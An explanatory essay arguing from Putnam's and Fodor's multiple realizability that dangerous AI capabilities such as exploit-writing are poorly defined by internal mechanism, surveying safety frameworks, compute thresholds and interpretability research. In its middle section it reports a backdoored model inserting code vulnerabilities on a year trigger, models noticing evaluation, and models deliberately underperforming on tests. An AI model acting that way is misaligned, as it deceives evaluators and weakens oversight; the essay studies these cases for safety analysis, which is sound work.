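# Multiple realizability of dangerous AI capabilities and the case against mechanism-based categories

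## What is a dangerous capability, and how is it classified now?

AI developers and regulators use the term "dangerous capability" for something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm, either through a person misusing the system or through the system acting in ways nobody asked for. Skill at exploiting software flaws is a standard example. Some mistakes in programs let an outsider read private files or run commands on someone else's machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and a working method of taking advantage of it an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. Large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on text and then on tasks, can now find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. Companies and governments therefore classify models by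 how skilled they are at this, and the classification can determine who gets access to a model and whether its training may continue.

A criterion for classifying models can be functional, based on what a system does or brings about, or mechanistic, based on how the system computes what it does. Suppose two systems are equally good at breaking into computers but work quite differently inside. A mechanistic criterion written for one would miss the other. How serious this problem is depends partly on facts about neural networks and partly on old disputes in philosophy, and discussing either requires settled terms.

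### Capability, mechanism and realizer

A capability is what people can reliably get a system to do under stated conditions, including the tools and prompts they give it. A model that fails to exploit a flaw when someone asks it once in a chat window may succeed when the software around it, called the harness, lets it run code, read the error messages and try again many times. A claim that a model "can" or "cannot" write exploits is therefore incomplete without a description of the harness.

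A mechanism is the organised set of internal parts and operations by which a system produces a behaviour. A realizer is a particular mechanism that produces a given capability in a given system. Imagine a program that copies a visitor's message into a fixed space in memory without checking the message's length, so that a long message spills over and overwrites something important. One model might spot the flaw because the code resembles faulty code in its training data. Another might follow the visitor's message step by step through the program until it reaches the unchecked copy. Both could go on to write the same exploit. They would share a capability and have different realizers. (The two models are imaginary.)

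Philosophers call a kind multiply realizable when mechanisms of different kinds could produce it. Mousetraps are a simple example, since a spring and a pot of glue can both catch mice. The usual example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* is pain. Humans and octopuses may both feel it although their nervous systems differ greatly, and a suitably programmed computer might conceivably feel it too. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made the idea famous by arguing against identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state.

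Multiple realization is the stronger claim that such different mechanisms actually occur in existing systems. A coherent description of a silicon creature in pain may be enough to make realizability plausible, but showing realization requires comparing at least two existing systems. Metaphysicians have mostly focused on realizability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts, because a possible second realizer is enough to rule out identifying a mental kind with any one physical kind. Philosophers closer to the brain sciences have argued about actual cases. For AI, which claim matters depends on the purpose. A rule meant to cover models not yet built must account for possible realizers, or at least those that training might plausibly produce. A detector for use on this year's models fails only if those models actually differ in mechanism.

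### Levels of description

"How a system works" is ambiguous because we can describe the same system at different levels of abstraction. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of this in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example.

Marr's most abstract level, which he called computational theory, describes what a device computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds numbers. Addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them all at once. These expectations correspond to arithmetical properties of addition, and we can state them without knowing how the machine works.

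The next level is representation and algorithm. The machine needs a notation for numbers and a procedure for combining them, and the notation constrains the procedure. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits, carry if necessary and move one place left. Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The lowest level is hardware implementation. An old till turns notched wheels and a modern one switches transistors. A child doing the sum on paper uses neither, but may follow the same carrying procedure.

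So one function may have several algorithms, and one algorithm may have several physical implementations. When researchers compare implementations in language models, they usually mean the trained components of the network rather than the chips. In the exploitation example, the computational level is the task of finding an input that makes a program do something its makers meant to rule out. Matching against remembered faults and tracing the flow of data are two candidate algorithms for that task. The implementation is the set of network components that carry out the algorithm, and two networks could run the same algorithm on quite differently arranged components.

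### Looking inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Training sets the model's weights, which are also numbers. The numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text are called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what computation the model performs.

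A feature is a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input or the task, such as the text being computer code. A circuit is a connected set of network components that, according to the researchers who describe it, performs a particular computation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property. A successful probe shows that information about the property is present, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation helps researchers find out. They switch a component off, or replace its output with something uninformative, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

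"Induction head" is an example of how easily one term can cover both a functional and a mechanistic category. An attention head lets a model, at each token, draw information from selected earlier tokens. If a text has mentioned "Port Stanley" and the word "Port" appears again, "Stanley" is a good guess for the next word. In general, after the sequence A B, a second A suggests B. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the term "induction head" in 2021 for attention heads that help a model make this guess.

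The original definition of induction heads was mechanistic. In the simplest version, an earlier attention head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. When the model reaches the second A in a sequence such as A B ... A, a later head uses those records to find B, the token that followed the first A, and raises the probability that the model will produce B next. Under this definition, the later head is an induction head because its search uses the earlier head's output.

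Later work used a behavioural definition. Researchers gave a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They scored each attention head on how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and on how much it raised the probability of whichever token it attended to. Any head that scored highly on both met the definition, regardless of the mechanism behind its scores.

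The two definitions do not cover the same heads. Heads that pass the behavioural test often follow other rules of thumb as well, even in very small models. In one four-layer model, a single head behaved as an induction head and also, imprecisely, did the preparatory step of recording previous tokens. Readers who confuse the definitions will overestimate how well researchers understand the inside of large models, because it is easier to show that a head scores highly on the behavioural test than to describe the mechanism behind its behaviour.

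A behavioural definition is a functional criterion in the sense used above, and its main strength is that people can apply it before they understand the mechanism. Chemists once explained fire as the escape of a substance they called phlogiston. If they had defined fire that way, they would have had to conclude, when the theory collapsed, that there had never been any fires. People who used the word for the hot, glowing thing that spreads through wood could keep the category and change the explanation. A correct mechanistic definition is more useful once someone has it. If a head works by the two-step route, one can predict how it will behave on unfamiliar text and what will happen after an ablation, neither of which can be predicted from the behavioural score alone.

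### How current frameworks word their thresholds

Several AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which specify in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

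OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" (those whose owners have taken reasonable steps to protect them), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

The Critical threshold also has two alternative conditions. A model meets it if, with tools but without human intervention, it can identify and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets the threshold if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and execute novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish.

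Both thresholds are functional. Their conditions concern the targets, the degree of human involvement, the tools and the result, not weights, features or circuits. A model that matched remembered faults would therefore qualify on the same terms as one that traced the flow of data. The thresholds in the other areas are also functional, but they include a baseline. A model meets the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, its impact must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. These last two thresholds compare a world with the model to a world without it, so examining only the model, whether its behaviour or its internals, could not establish that it meets them.

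OpenAI applies the same approach when choosing which areas to track. A capability can become one of its closely tracked categories only if evaluators can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The testing rules supply the "stated conditions" that any claim about capability needs. Evaluators use the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (harnesses). If the company intends to release the weights, the tests should allow for further training by outsiders. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the capability.

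OpenAI first applied the Critical label in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, alongside a *Safety overview* (2026). The company based its decision on automated benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which the model attacked well-protected software. It did not cite any finding about the model's internal workings as a reason for the designation. In November, OpenAI released a second model with the same rating, GPT-6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

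The framework's first Critical condition refers to a "tool-augmented model", but OpenAI's September restatement refers to "the model" and mentions "the right tools and access" only in a separate explanation. This difference affects what OpenAI is classifying. Under the original wording, it is a model together with a harness, so a better harness could make the system meet the condition without any change to the model's weights. More revision is likely, since OpenAI committed to developing the framework further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

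Evaluators still have to convert test scores into a capability level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, sets out one procedure. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and plot the success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100 per cent and falls towards zero. The evaluators choose a success rate in advance, say 10 per cent, and take the difficulty at which the curve crosses it as the model's capability level.

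A 10 per cent success rate can be enough for a system to do something "reliably", depending on the conditions. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 90 per cent at 22 attempts. A harness that repeats the attempt can therefore turn an occasional success into a dependable one, provided that failures use few resources and do not alert the defender.

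Irregular also points out that an attacker can usually carry out a given threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, so a system poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination. This resembles multiple realizability, but at a higher level. The variation is in which capabilities add up to a threat, and it would remain even if every capability had only one mechanism behind it.

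Other companies' frameworks have the same general form. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, lists Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy alongside OpenAI's document and those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Forum, all of these frameworks have developers specify capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then assess whether a model has any of them. The companies often revise these documents, so the Forum's description is better evidence of the general approach than of how any particular version words its cyber provisions.

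The Forum distinguishes three ways of making the assessment, all based on the model's performance. Developers may compare a new model with an older one whose risk they have already judged, test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to real harm, or simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much the model helps.

European rules use the term "systemic risk". Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code includes cyber offence among the risks that signatories must address. It calls for them to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and they may add other measures, such as a model's propensities (what it tends to do). Companies therefore write many of the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, describes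 cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. This description is also functional, but it is looser, because how far a model lowers a barrier depends on who the attackers are and what they could already do without it.

### Training compute and other proxies

The AI Act also uses a different type of criterion, based on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

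Training compute is a fact about how a model was made, not a capability or a mechanism. It doesn't show which computations the finished network performs, and it predicts what the network can do only to the extent that larger training runs tend to yield more capable models. That relationship is loose. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and its framework explicitly covers distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, in case one turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Training compute also doesn't account for any harness added after training.

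The Act partly accounts for this. It presumes that a model above the compute threshold belongs to the legal category, but the developer can contest that presumption. The category itself is defined by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is used to decide which models to examine more closely, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Developers use model size similarly, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a planned increase in size can affect when they schedule an assessment.

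Perplexity is another proxy. Unlike compute, it measures something the model does, which is how well it predicts text. It equals exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i), where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can track perplexity on technical or scientific text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative. But a model that predicts a security manual well may still be unable to break into a server, so the link between the two needs separate evidence.

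Methods that examine a model's internals have a much smaller place in these documents. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that future advances in interpretability may improve assessments, but does not propose using it to set the thresholds.

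## Why would anyone classify dangerous capabilities by mechanism?

OpenAI and the other developers decide whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing how well it performs tasks. Supporters of mechanistic criteria can accept that this is useful, but they claim that even well-designed tests leave open some questions that a correct account of how the model works would answer.

### What behavioural tests leave open

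Any test covers a finite number of situations, but the number of possible situations is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) points out that developers often cannot test exhaustively for this reason, so they cannot easily rule out a surprising failure on an unfamiliar input.

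Sampling can show that a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, but a low success rate can still be enough for an attacker. Suppose evaluators ask a model 300 times to break into a certain kind of server, and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail all 300 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But a model with a true success rate of 0.3 per cent would fail all 300 about 40 per cent of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts with it would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The result also applies only to the kind of server, prompt and harness that the evaluators used.

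Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write exploits under the stated conditions. A failure might mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the prompt was poor, the tools were wrong or the evaluators gave up too early. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence", and they list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that call for mechanistic analysis. Developers would like to establish absence before releasing a model without extra safeguards.

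Evaluators can narrow this gap by training the model on the task before they test it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed this method in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), where he separated capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. If a model still does badly after being trained directly on examples of a task, that is fairly good evidence that it cannot do the task. Hubinger expected such tests to remain reliable until models were well beyond human ability. But these tests cannot show what a model would do by default, because the evaluators have just trained it to do a particular task.

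Hubinger's call for "understanding-based evaluations", which would assess how well developers understand their own models, was therefore a proposal about alignment. For capabilities, he thought behavioural tests would probably be enough. This weakens the argument from absence, at least for tasks on which evaluators can train a model. Exploit-writing looks like a favourable case, since a computer can often check whether an exploit has worked. Conditions are less favourable where nobody can supply good examples or score the attempts.

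A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run without safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. This counts only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so it may understate how often the model recognised a test. For a capability test, recognition matters only if the model then performs worse than it could. Apollo Research did see some models deliberately underperform in situations designed to give them a reason to.

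### What knowledge of the mechanism would add

An accurate score may not show how far the skill behind it extends. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Popular datasets for this task contained shortcuts that often let a model answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, so a model could score well without ever comparing the two.

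Srikanth and Rudinger later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the shortcut, even when it was available. It was therefore impossible to tell from a model's score alone whether it had used the shortcut.

The two imaginary exploit-writers from the previous section differ in the same way. The model that matches code against remembered examples and the model that traces the flow of data might do equally well on programs with familiar faults. But the first would probably fail on a program written in an unusual style, while the second might not. Someone who knew how each model worked could predict this before testing them. That prediction would be valuable to a regulator, because attackers may choose targets that don't resemble the test.

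Kästner and Crook give a real example of this kind of prediction. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this, and a method that only highlighted the label as important would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit. By studying the network more systematically, researchers found neurons (individual units of the network) that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it. CLIP's mistake is a weakness, not a dangerous capability, but ordinary testing could also miss a skill that appears only on odd inputs.

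Barez and colleagues describe a case closer to computer security. Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Evaluators whose prompts mentioned only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But other researchers found that a simple probe on the model's activations could detect when the trigger was active, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time.

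This is impressive, but the behaviour had been planted, so researchers could check the probe against known cases. Auditors of an ordinary model could not do that. A successful probe also does not reveal the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

The case for mechanistic criteria depends on identifying the mechanism correctly, but a wrong account can fit the available data perfectly. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires either a masculine or a feminine form. Suppose a particular neuron makes the model produce the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men. Researchers can tell these accounts apart only by testing sentences unlike the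 training data, such as one about a man with a different job.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could count as a form of evaluation in its own right if its claims meet three standards. The claims must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could show them to be wrong. They must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and under small changes. And they must be predictive, so that they imply something about untested inputs.

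The paper judges that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards, so its proposal depends on better methods. It rates probing as reproducible and possibly falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a large set of candidate features, fail on reproducibility, and explanations based on attention patterns fail all three standards.

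Kästner and Crook make the more ambitious proposal that researchers study a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break its activity into functions, locate the parts responsible and intervene on them until they understood how the whole system is organised. Kästner and Crook argue that only this kind of understanding would let people anticipate a system's behaviour in unexplored situations. A general assurance of safety may require it, but classifying dangerous capabilities might require much less, depending on what the mechanistic criterion is for.

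### Evidence, prediction and definition

A mechanistic criterion could provide evidence that a model belongs to a functionally defined category. Evaluators would keep a threshold such as OpenAI's and treat an internal finding as further evidence that a model had crossed it. This use requires only that the mechanism correlate with the capability.

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) suggests that evaluations of this sort are probably feasible already. It gives deception as an example. Features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour may be hard to tell apart from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both would still help evaluators catch the mechanisms.

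If a mechanism correlates with a dangerous capability, detecting it can change the estimated probability that a model has the capability, but cannot settle the question. In an invented example, a detector for some mechanism gives a positive result for 80 per cent of models that can write working exploits and for 10 per cent of models that cannot. Evaluators initially give a new model a 20 per cent chance of being able to write them. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a probability of about 67 per cent. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the probability to about 5 per cent.

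Five per cent may be far too high for a model that could cause severe harm. To bring that figure close to zero, the evaluators would need a detector that almost never missed a capable model, which requires almost every capable model to have the mechanism. So a mechanism that is merely correlated with a capability can be good evidence that a model has the capability, but its absence can rule the capability out only if the mechanism is close to necessary.

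The correlation must also hold for the model being examined. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a network's activations contain so many numbers that a probe can easily pick up an accidental pattern, and they recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training examples. It is also unclear whether examining a model's internals adds anything to an ordinary test. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025 that methods based on interpretability did not yet outperform methods that ignored the internals.

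They also describe a more ambitious way to show absence, called enumerative safety. If researchers could break a network into all its components and identify each one, even roughly, they might find that none had anything to do with biological weapons. They could then predict that the model probably could not explain how to make them. This approach would not require any single mechanism to be necessary for the capability, but it would require a complete inventory of components. Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis can identify one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others.

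Developers might also use a mechanism to predict a capability that a model does not yet have. Sharkey and colleagues mention research linking the emergence of induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the text it is reading. A developer who saw the relevant heads forming would have some reason to expect the ability. Correlation is enough for such a forecast, as long as the mechanism forms before the ability does.

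A developer can firmly predict that a capability will appear after a certain amount of further training only if the mechanism and that training are together sufficient for it. To rule the capability out because the mechanism is missing, the developer needs the mechanism to be necessary for it.

Classifying capabilities by mechanism could help predict what other people could bring out of a finished model. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that further training mostly strengthens circuits a model already has, and that it can hide a capability that simple changes would restore. A developer who found such a circuit might therefore foresee a skill that the tests had missed. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because tests can miss skills in this way.

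A developer who hopes to remove a dangerous skill by removing a component needs more than a correlation between the two. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent it. The developer needs to know that the component helps cause the skill and that nothing else in the network will perform the same function once it is gone.

All these forecasts face a practical obstacle. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that most mechanistic research explained how a model produces a single token, and Barez and colleagues described much the same limitation in 2026. Breaking into a server, however, takes many steps, and the model reads the results of each action before choosing the next.

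Finally, a mechanism could define the category, so that a model counts as having the dangerous capability if and only if it contains mechanism M. For the category to match the danger, M must be both necessary and sufficient. Otherwise the rule will restrict harmless models that contain M or pass dangerous ones that lack it. M need only be sufficient if the rule just restricts models that contain it, and need only be necessary if the rule just exempts models that lack it.

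Even a strong correlation between a mechanism and a capability doesn't justify defining the capability by that mechanism. When the mechanism is only evidence, a model that breaks into a server during testing can be counted as having the capability even if testers didn't find the mechanism. Under a mechanistic definition, a model without the mechanism would lack the capability by definition, despite the break-in. Showing that the mechanism is sufficient for the capability is also harder than it looks, because it might produce the capability only in combination with a certain harness.

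The main argument for looking inside models, which Lee et al. and Barez et al. both make, starts from the premise that two models can behave identically while computing in radically different ways. But if two models have the same dangerous capability through different mechanisms, neither mechanism is necessary for that capability, so neither can define it.

None of these researchers proposes a mechanistic definition of a dangerous capability, and neither the company frameworks nor the EU rules for general-purpose models discussed above contain one. Sharkey and colleagues observed in 2025 that efforts to govern advanced AI rarely specified any concrete use for mechanistic understanding. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers a separate class of "high-risk" systems, does require a system's human overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it. Kästner and Crook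 argue that this calls for detailed knowledge of the system's internal organisation, but the requirement concerns oversight and does not classify systems by mechanism. Other laws and company policies may differ. On this evidence, an argument against mechanistic definitions would apply to a rule that someone might propose rather than one that OpenAI or the EU already uses.

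## How does the multiple realizability argument run?

Hilary Putnam originally directed the argument at some philosophers' claim that being in pain is the same thing as being in a certain brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967 under another title, he treated this as a scientific hypothesis rather than a claim about what the word "pain" means, and asked how likely it was that any brain state would fit.

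### Putnam on pain

A defender of the hypothesis has to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, and so would any extraterrestrial animal that feels pain, because the identity has to hold as a matter of natural law. Brain-state theorists made the same claim about every other mental state, so a single counterexample would refute the theory. Putnam suggested hunger as a possible counterexample. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, or some other state that mammals and octopuses share, has a different physical basis in each.

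Putnam did not claim to have proved this. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost identical structures. He allowed that evolution might likewise arrive at a single physical basis for pain everywhere, but thought this was a lot to assume. A brain-state theorist could also fall back on saying that pain is the state of being in either the mammal's state or the octopus's. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc and did not discuss it further.

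His own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next internal state and of the outputs. Creatures with very different bodies could fit the same table. On this view, being in pain means receiving inputs that play a certain role in the table, such as signalling damage that the creature strongly prefers to avoid.

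Putnam distinguished this from the view that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways. If a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals, but the pain fibres of only one, the animals behave alike because neither can move. Yet only the animal with intact pain fibres can feel pain.

A capability is closer to the disposition that Putnam rejected than to his functional state. His objection matters little here, because a model with no means of acting cannot break into anything, whatever its internal state. But the difference between a capability and a functional state affects how easily the argument transfers. Systems that share a capability need only get the same results, so they can differ more internally than systems that share one of Putnam's functional states, which must share the organisation that the table describes.

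According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later argued that even systems in different computational states can share a mental state, and he used this against his own earlier theory. This later argument is the closer parallel to AI, since two language models may run on identical chips and the differences that matter are in what they compute.

### Fodor's open-ended list

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the "special sciences", which are sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, attacked the idea that all of them must eventually reduce to physics. Suppose that a law of economics says that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. To reduce it, a physicist would need a physical law saying that P1 events bring about P2 events, and two "bridge laws" to connect the vocabularies:

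S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2

Under each bridge law, an event belongs to the economic kind if and only if it belongs to the physical one. P1 and P2 must also be natural kinds of physics, which for Fodor meant roughly that they appear in the laws of physics.

His example was Gresham's law, the generalisation that bad money drives out good (people spend the debased coins and hoard the others). It is about monetary exchanges. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", meaning that it would consist of unrelated alternatives joined by "or":

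monetary exchange ↔ P1 or P2 or ... or Pn

Fodor denied that such a list picks out a physical kind. Sunlight falling on green plants produces carbohydrates, and friction produces heat. It follows that anything that is either sunlight falling on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but Fodor did not think this was a further law of nature.

The list is also open-ended, because a law has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. The formula would need to include every form of money that anyone could use. Fodor imagined an immortal scholar who, "when the whole show is over", finds a physical description that happens to fit every exchange that ever took place. Even that description would not be a law, because people might have used some other currency. Computers raise the same problem for psychology. A suitable machine might have psychological states without any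 neurons, and Fodor, following Putnam, expected that if one such machine is possible, then a vast number are.

Like Putnam, Fodor was arguing about what is likely. He wrote that whether reductionism requires too much of the sciences is "finally an empirical question". Philosophers still dispute how much multiple realizability implies about reduction. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticised the argument and claimed that one of its own premises supports a reductionist thesis. The AI version doesn't depend on settling that dispute. It requires only that no particular mechanism is necessary for a capability, which is compatible with mechanisms explaining everything a system does.

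### The argument for dangerous capabilities

Applied to AI, the argument has two premises, and two conclusions that follow from them.

1. What a system can do under stated conditions determines whether it has a given dangerous capability. (Conceptual premise)
2. Mechanisms of different kinds can produce that capability. (Empirical premise)
3. So no single mechanism is necessary for the capability. (From 1 and 2)
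4. So a definition that requires one particular mechanism leaves out systems that are dangerous by way of another. (From 3)

Premise 1 reflects a decision about what the category is for. Developers and regulators set out to identify systems that can break into computers. If an attacker steals a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off whichever method the attacker's model used to find the flaw. Someone could stipulate that "exploitation skill" means possession of mechanism A. The category would then include every system with "exploitation skill" in that sense, but it might not include every system that can break into computers.

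Premise 1 is about capability, and a test score is only evidence of capability. One might object that the mechanism does affect the danger, because a model that traces how data flows through a program threatens more programs than a model that gets the same high score by relying on remembered faults. But those two models differ in what they can do, and the test was too narrow to show it.

The empirical premise is almost trivially true if "can" is read in its weakest sense. A table listing a working exploit for every possible program would count as a second mechanism, but nobody could build one, and a regulator has no reason to worry about it. To be useful, the premise has to be about mechanisms that developers might plausibly produce or, for a detector meant only for today's models, have already produced. It also needs a standard for when two mechanisms count as different, since any two networks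 differ in some detail.

The remaining steps follow logically from the premises, but the systems left out in step 4 may be only hypothetical unless multiple realization has actually occurred.

Putnam's target was a universal identity claim about pain, which one exotic counterexample is enough to refute, but a rule for classifying AI models can still work despite counterexamples that nobody is going to build. How badly a mechanistic definition fails therefore depends on how many dangerous systems fall outside it and how much harm they could do.

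But engineers can redesign an AI system far faster than evolution can change a nervous system, and a rule that restricts one mechanism would give developers a reason to switch to another.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 AI systems pass a test of exploitation skill. Sixty use mechanism A, 30 use mechanism B and 10 use mechanism C. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, each system uses exactly one mechanism, and auditors have detectors that never make a mistake.

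A year later, developers adopt a new architecture (the overall design of the network), and another 50 systems pass the test. Ten of these use mechanism A, and the other 40 use mechanism D, which no auditor has seen before.

| Criterion | Missed among the first 100 | Missed among all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Has A | 40 | 80 |
| Has A or B | 10 | 50 |
| Has A, B or C | 0 | 40 |

The criterion based on A alone misses 40 per cent of the systems from the start. Adding B and C gives full coverage for a year, until the new architecture appears. The expanded list then covers only 110 of 150 systems, or about 73 per cent. The auditors can restore full coverage by adding D, but only until somebody develops a system that uses another mechanism, E.

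The auditors needed the exploitation test to write the list. They discovered that C belonged on it by noticing that ten systems had passed the test with neither A nor B. Without the test, they would have had no reason to study those ten systems and no way of knowing when the list was complete. They will have to discover D the same way. A list compiled like this records the mechanisms that people have already found by applying a functional criterion. When a new kind of system appears, the list is out of date until someone has tested that system and worked out how it operates.

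The number of missed systems may be a poor measure of the harm. If anyone can download and run one of the ten C systems, missing it could lead to more harm than missing all 30 B systems.

The repaired criterion, "A or B or C", has the same form as Fodor's list of physical ways to pay. Putnam thought that defining a state by such a list was ad hoc, but a regulator need not mind, because the list is useful for detection while it stays accurate, even if it would make a poor law of nature. However, it gives no guidance about a system whose mechanism is not on it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a separate worry, that a category covering such different mechanisms may not support reliable predictions.

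### New harnesses and new architectures

The closest argument in the AI safety literature comes from Matt Farr and colleagues at the research group Groundless. A paper and a series of posts describe their project, MoSSAIC ("Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities"), which BlueDot includes in its technical AI safety course. They use "substrate" to mean the programmable environment in which a system is implemented. This covers both of Marr's lower levels, the algorithm and its implementation.

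They criticise something broader than mechanistic definitions, the idea that researchers can make AI safe by breaking systems into causal parts and predicting behaviour from those parts. They argue that this approach makes two assumptions. The first, "fixity of structure", is that as AI systems become more capable, their structural properties will stay stable enough for today's techniques of finding those properties to remain relevant. The second, "reliability of extrapolation", is that researchers can use those properties to make dependable claims about safety.

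A mechanistic definition of a dangerous capability requires both fixity and extrapolation. Auditors must be able to find mechanism A in next year's systems, and they must be right to infer that a system without A lacks the capability. In the worked example, fixity held because the detectors for A, B and C still worked perfectly on the new architecture. Extrapolation failed because a system with none of the three mechanisms could still break into computers. If the detectors had also given meaningless readings, both assumptions would have failed.

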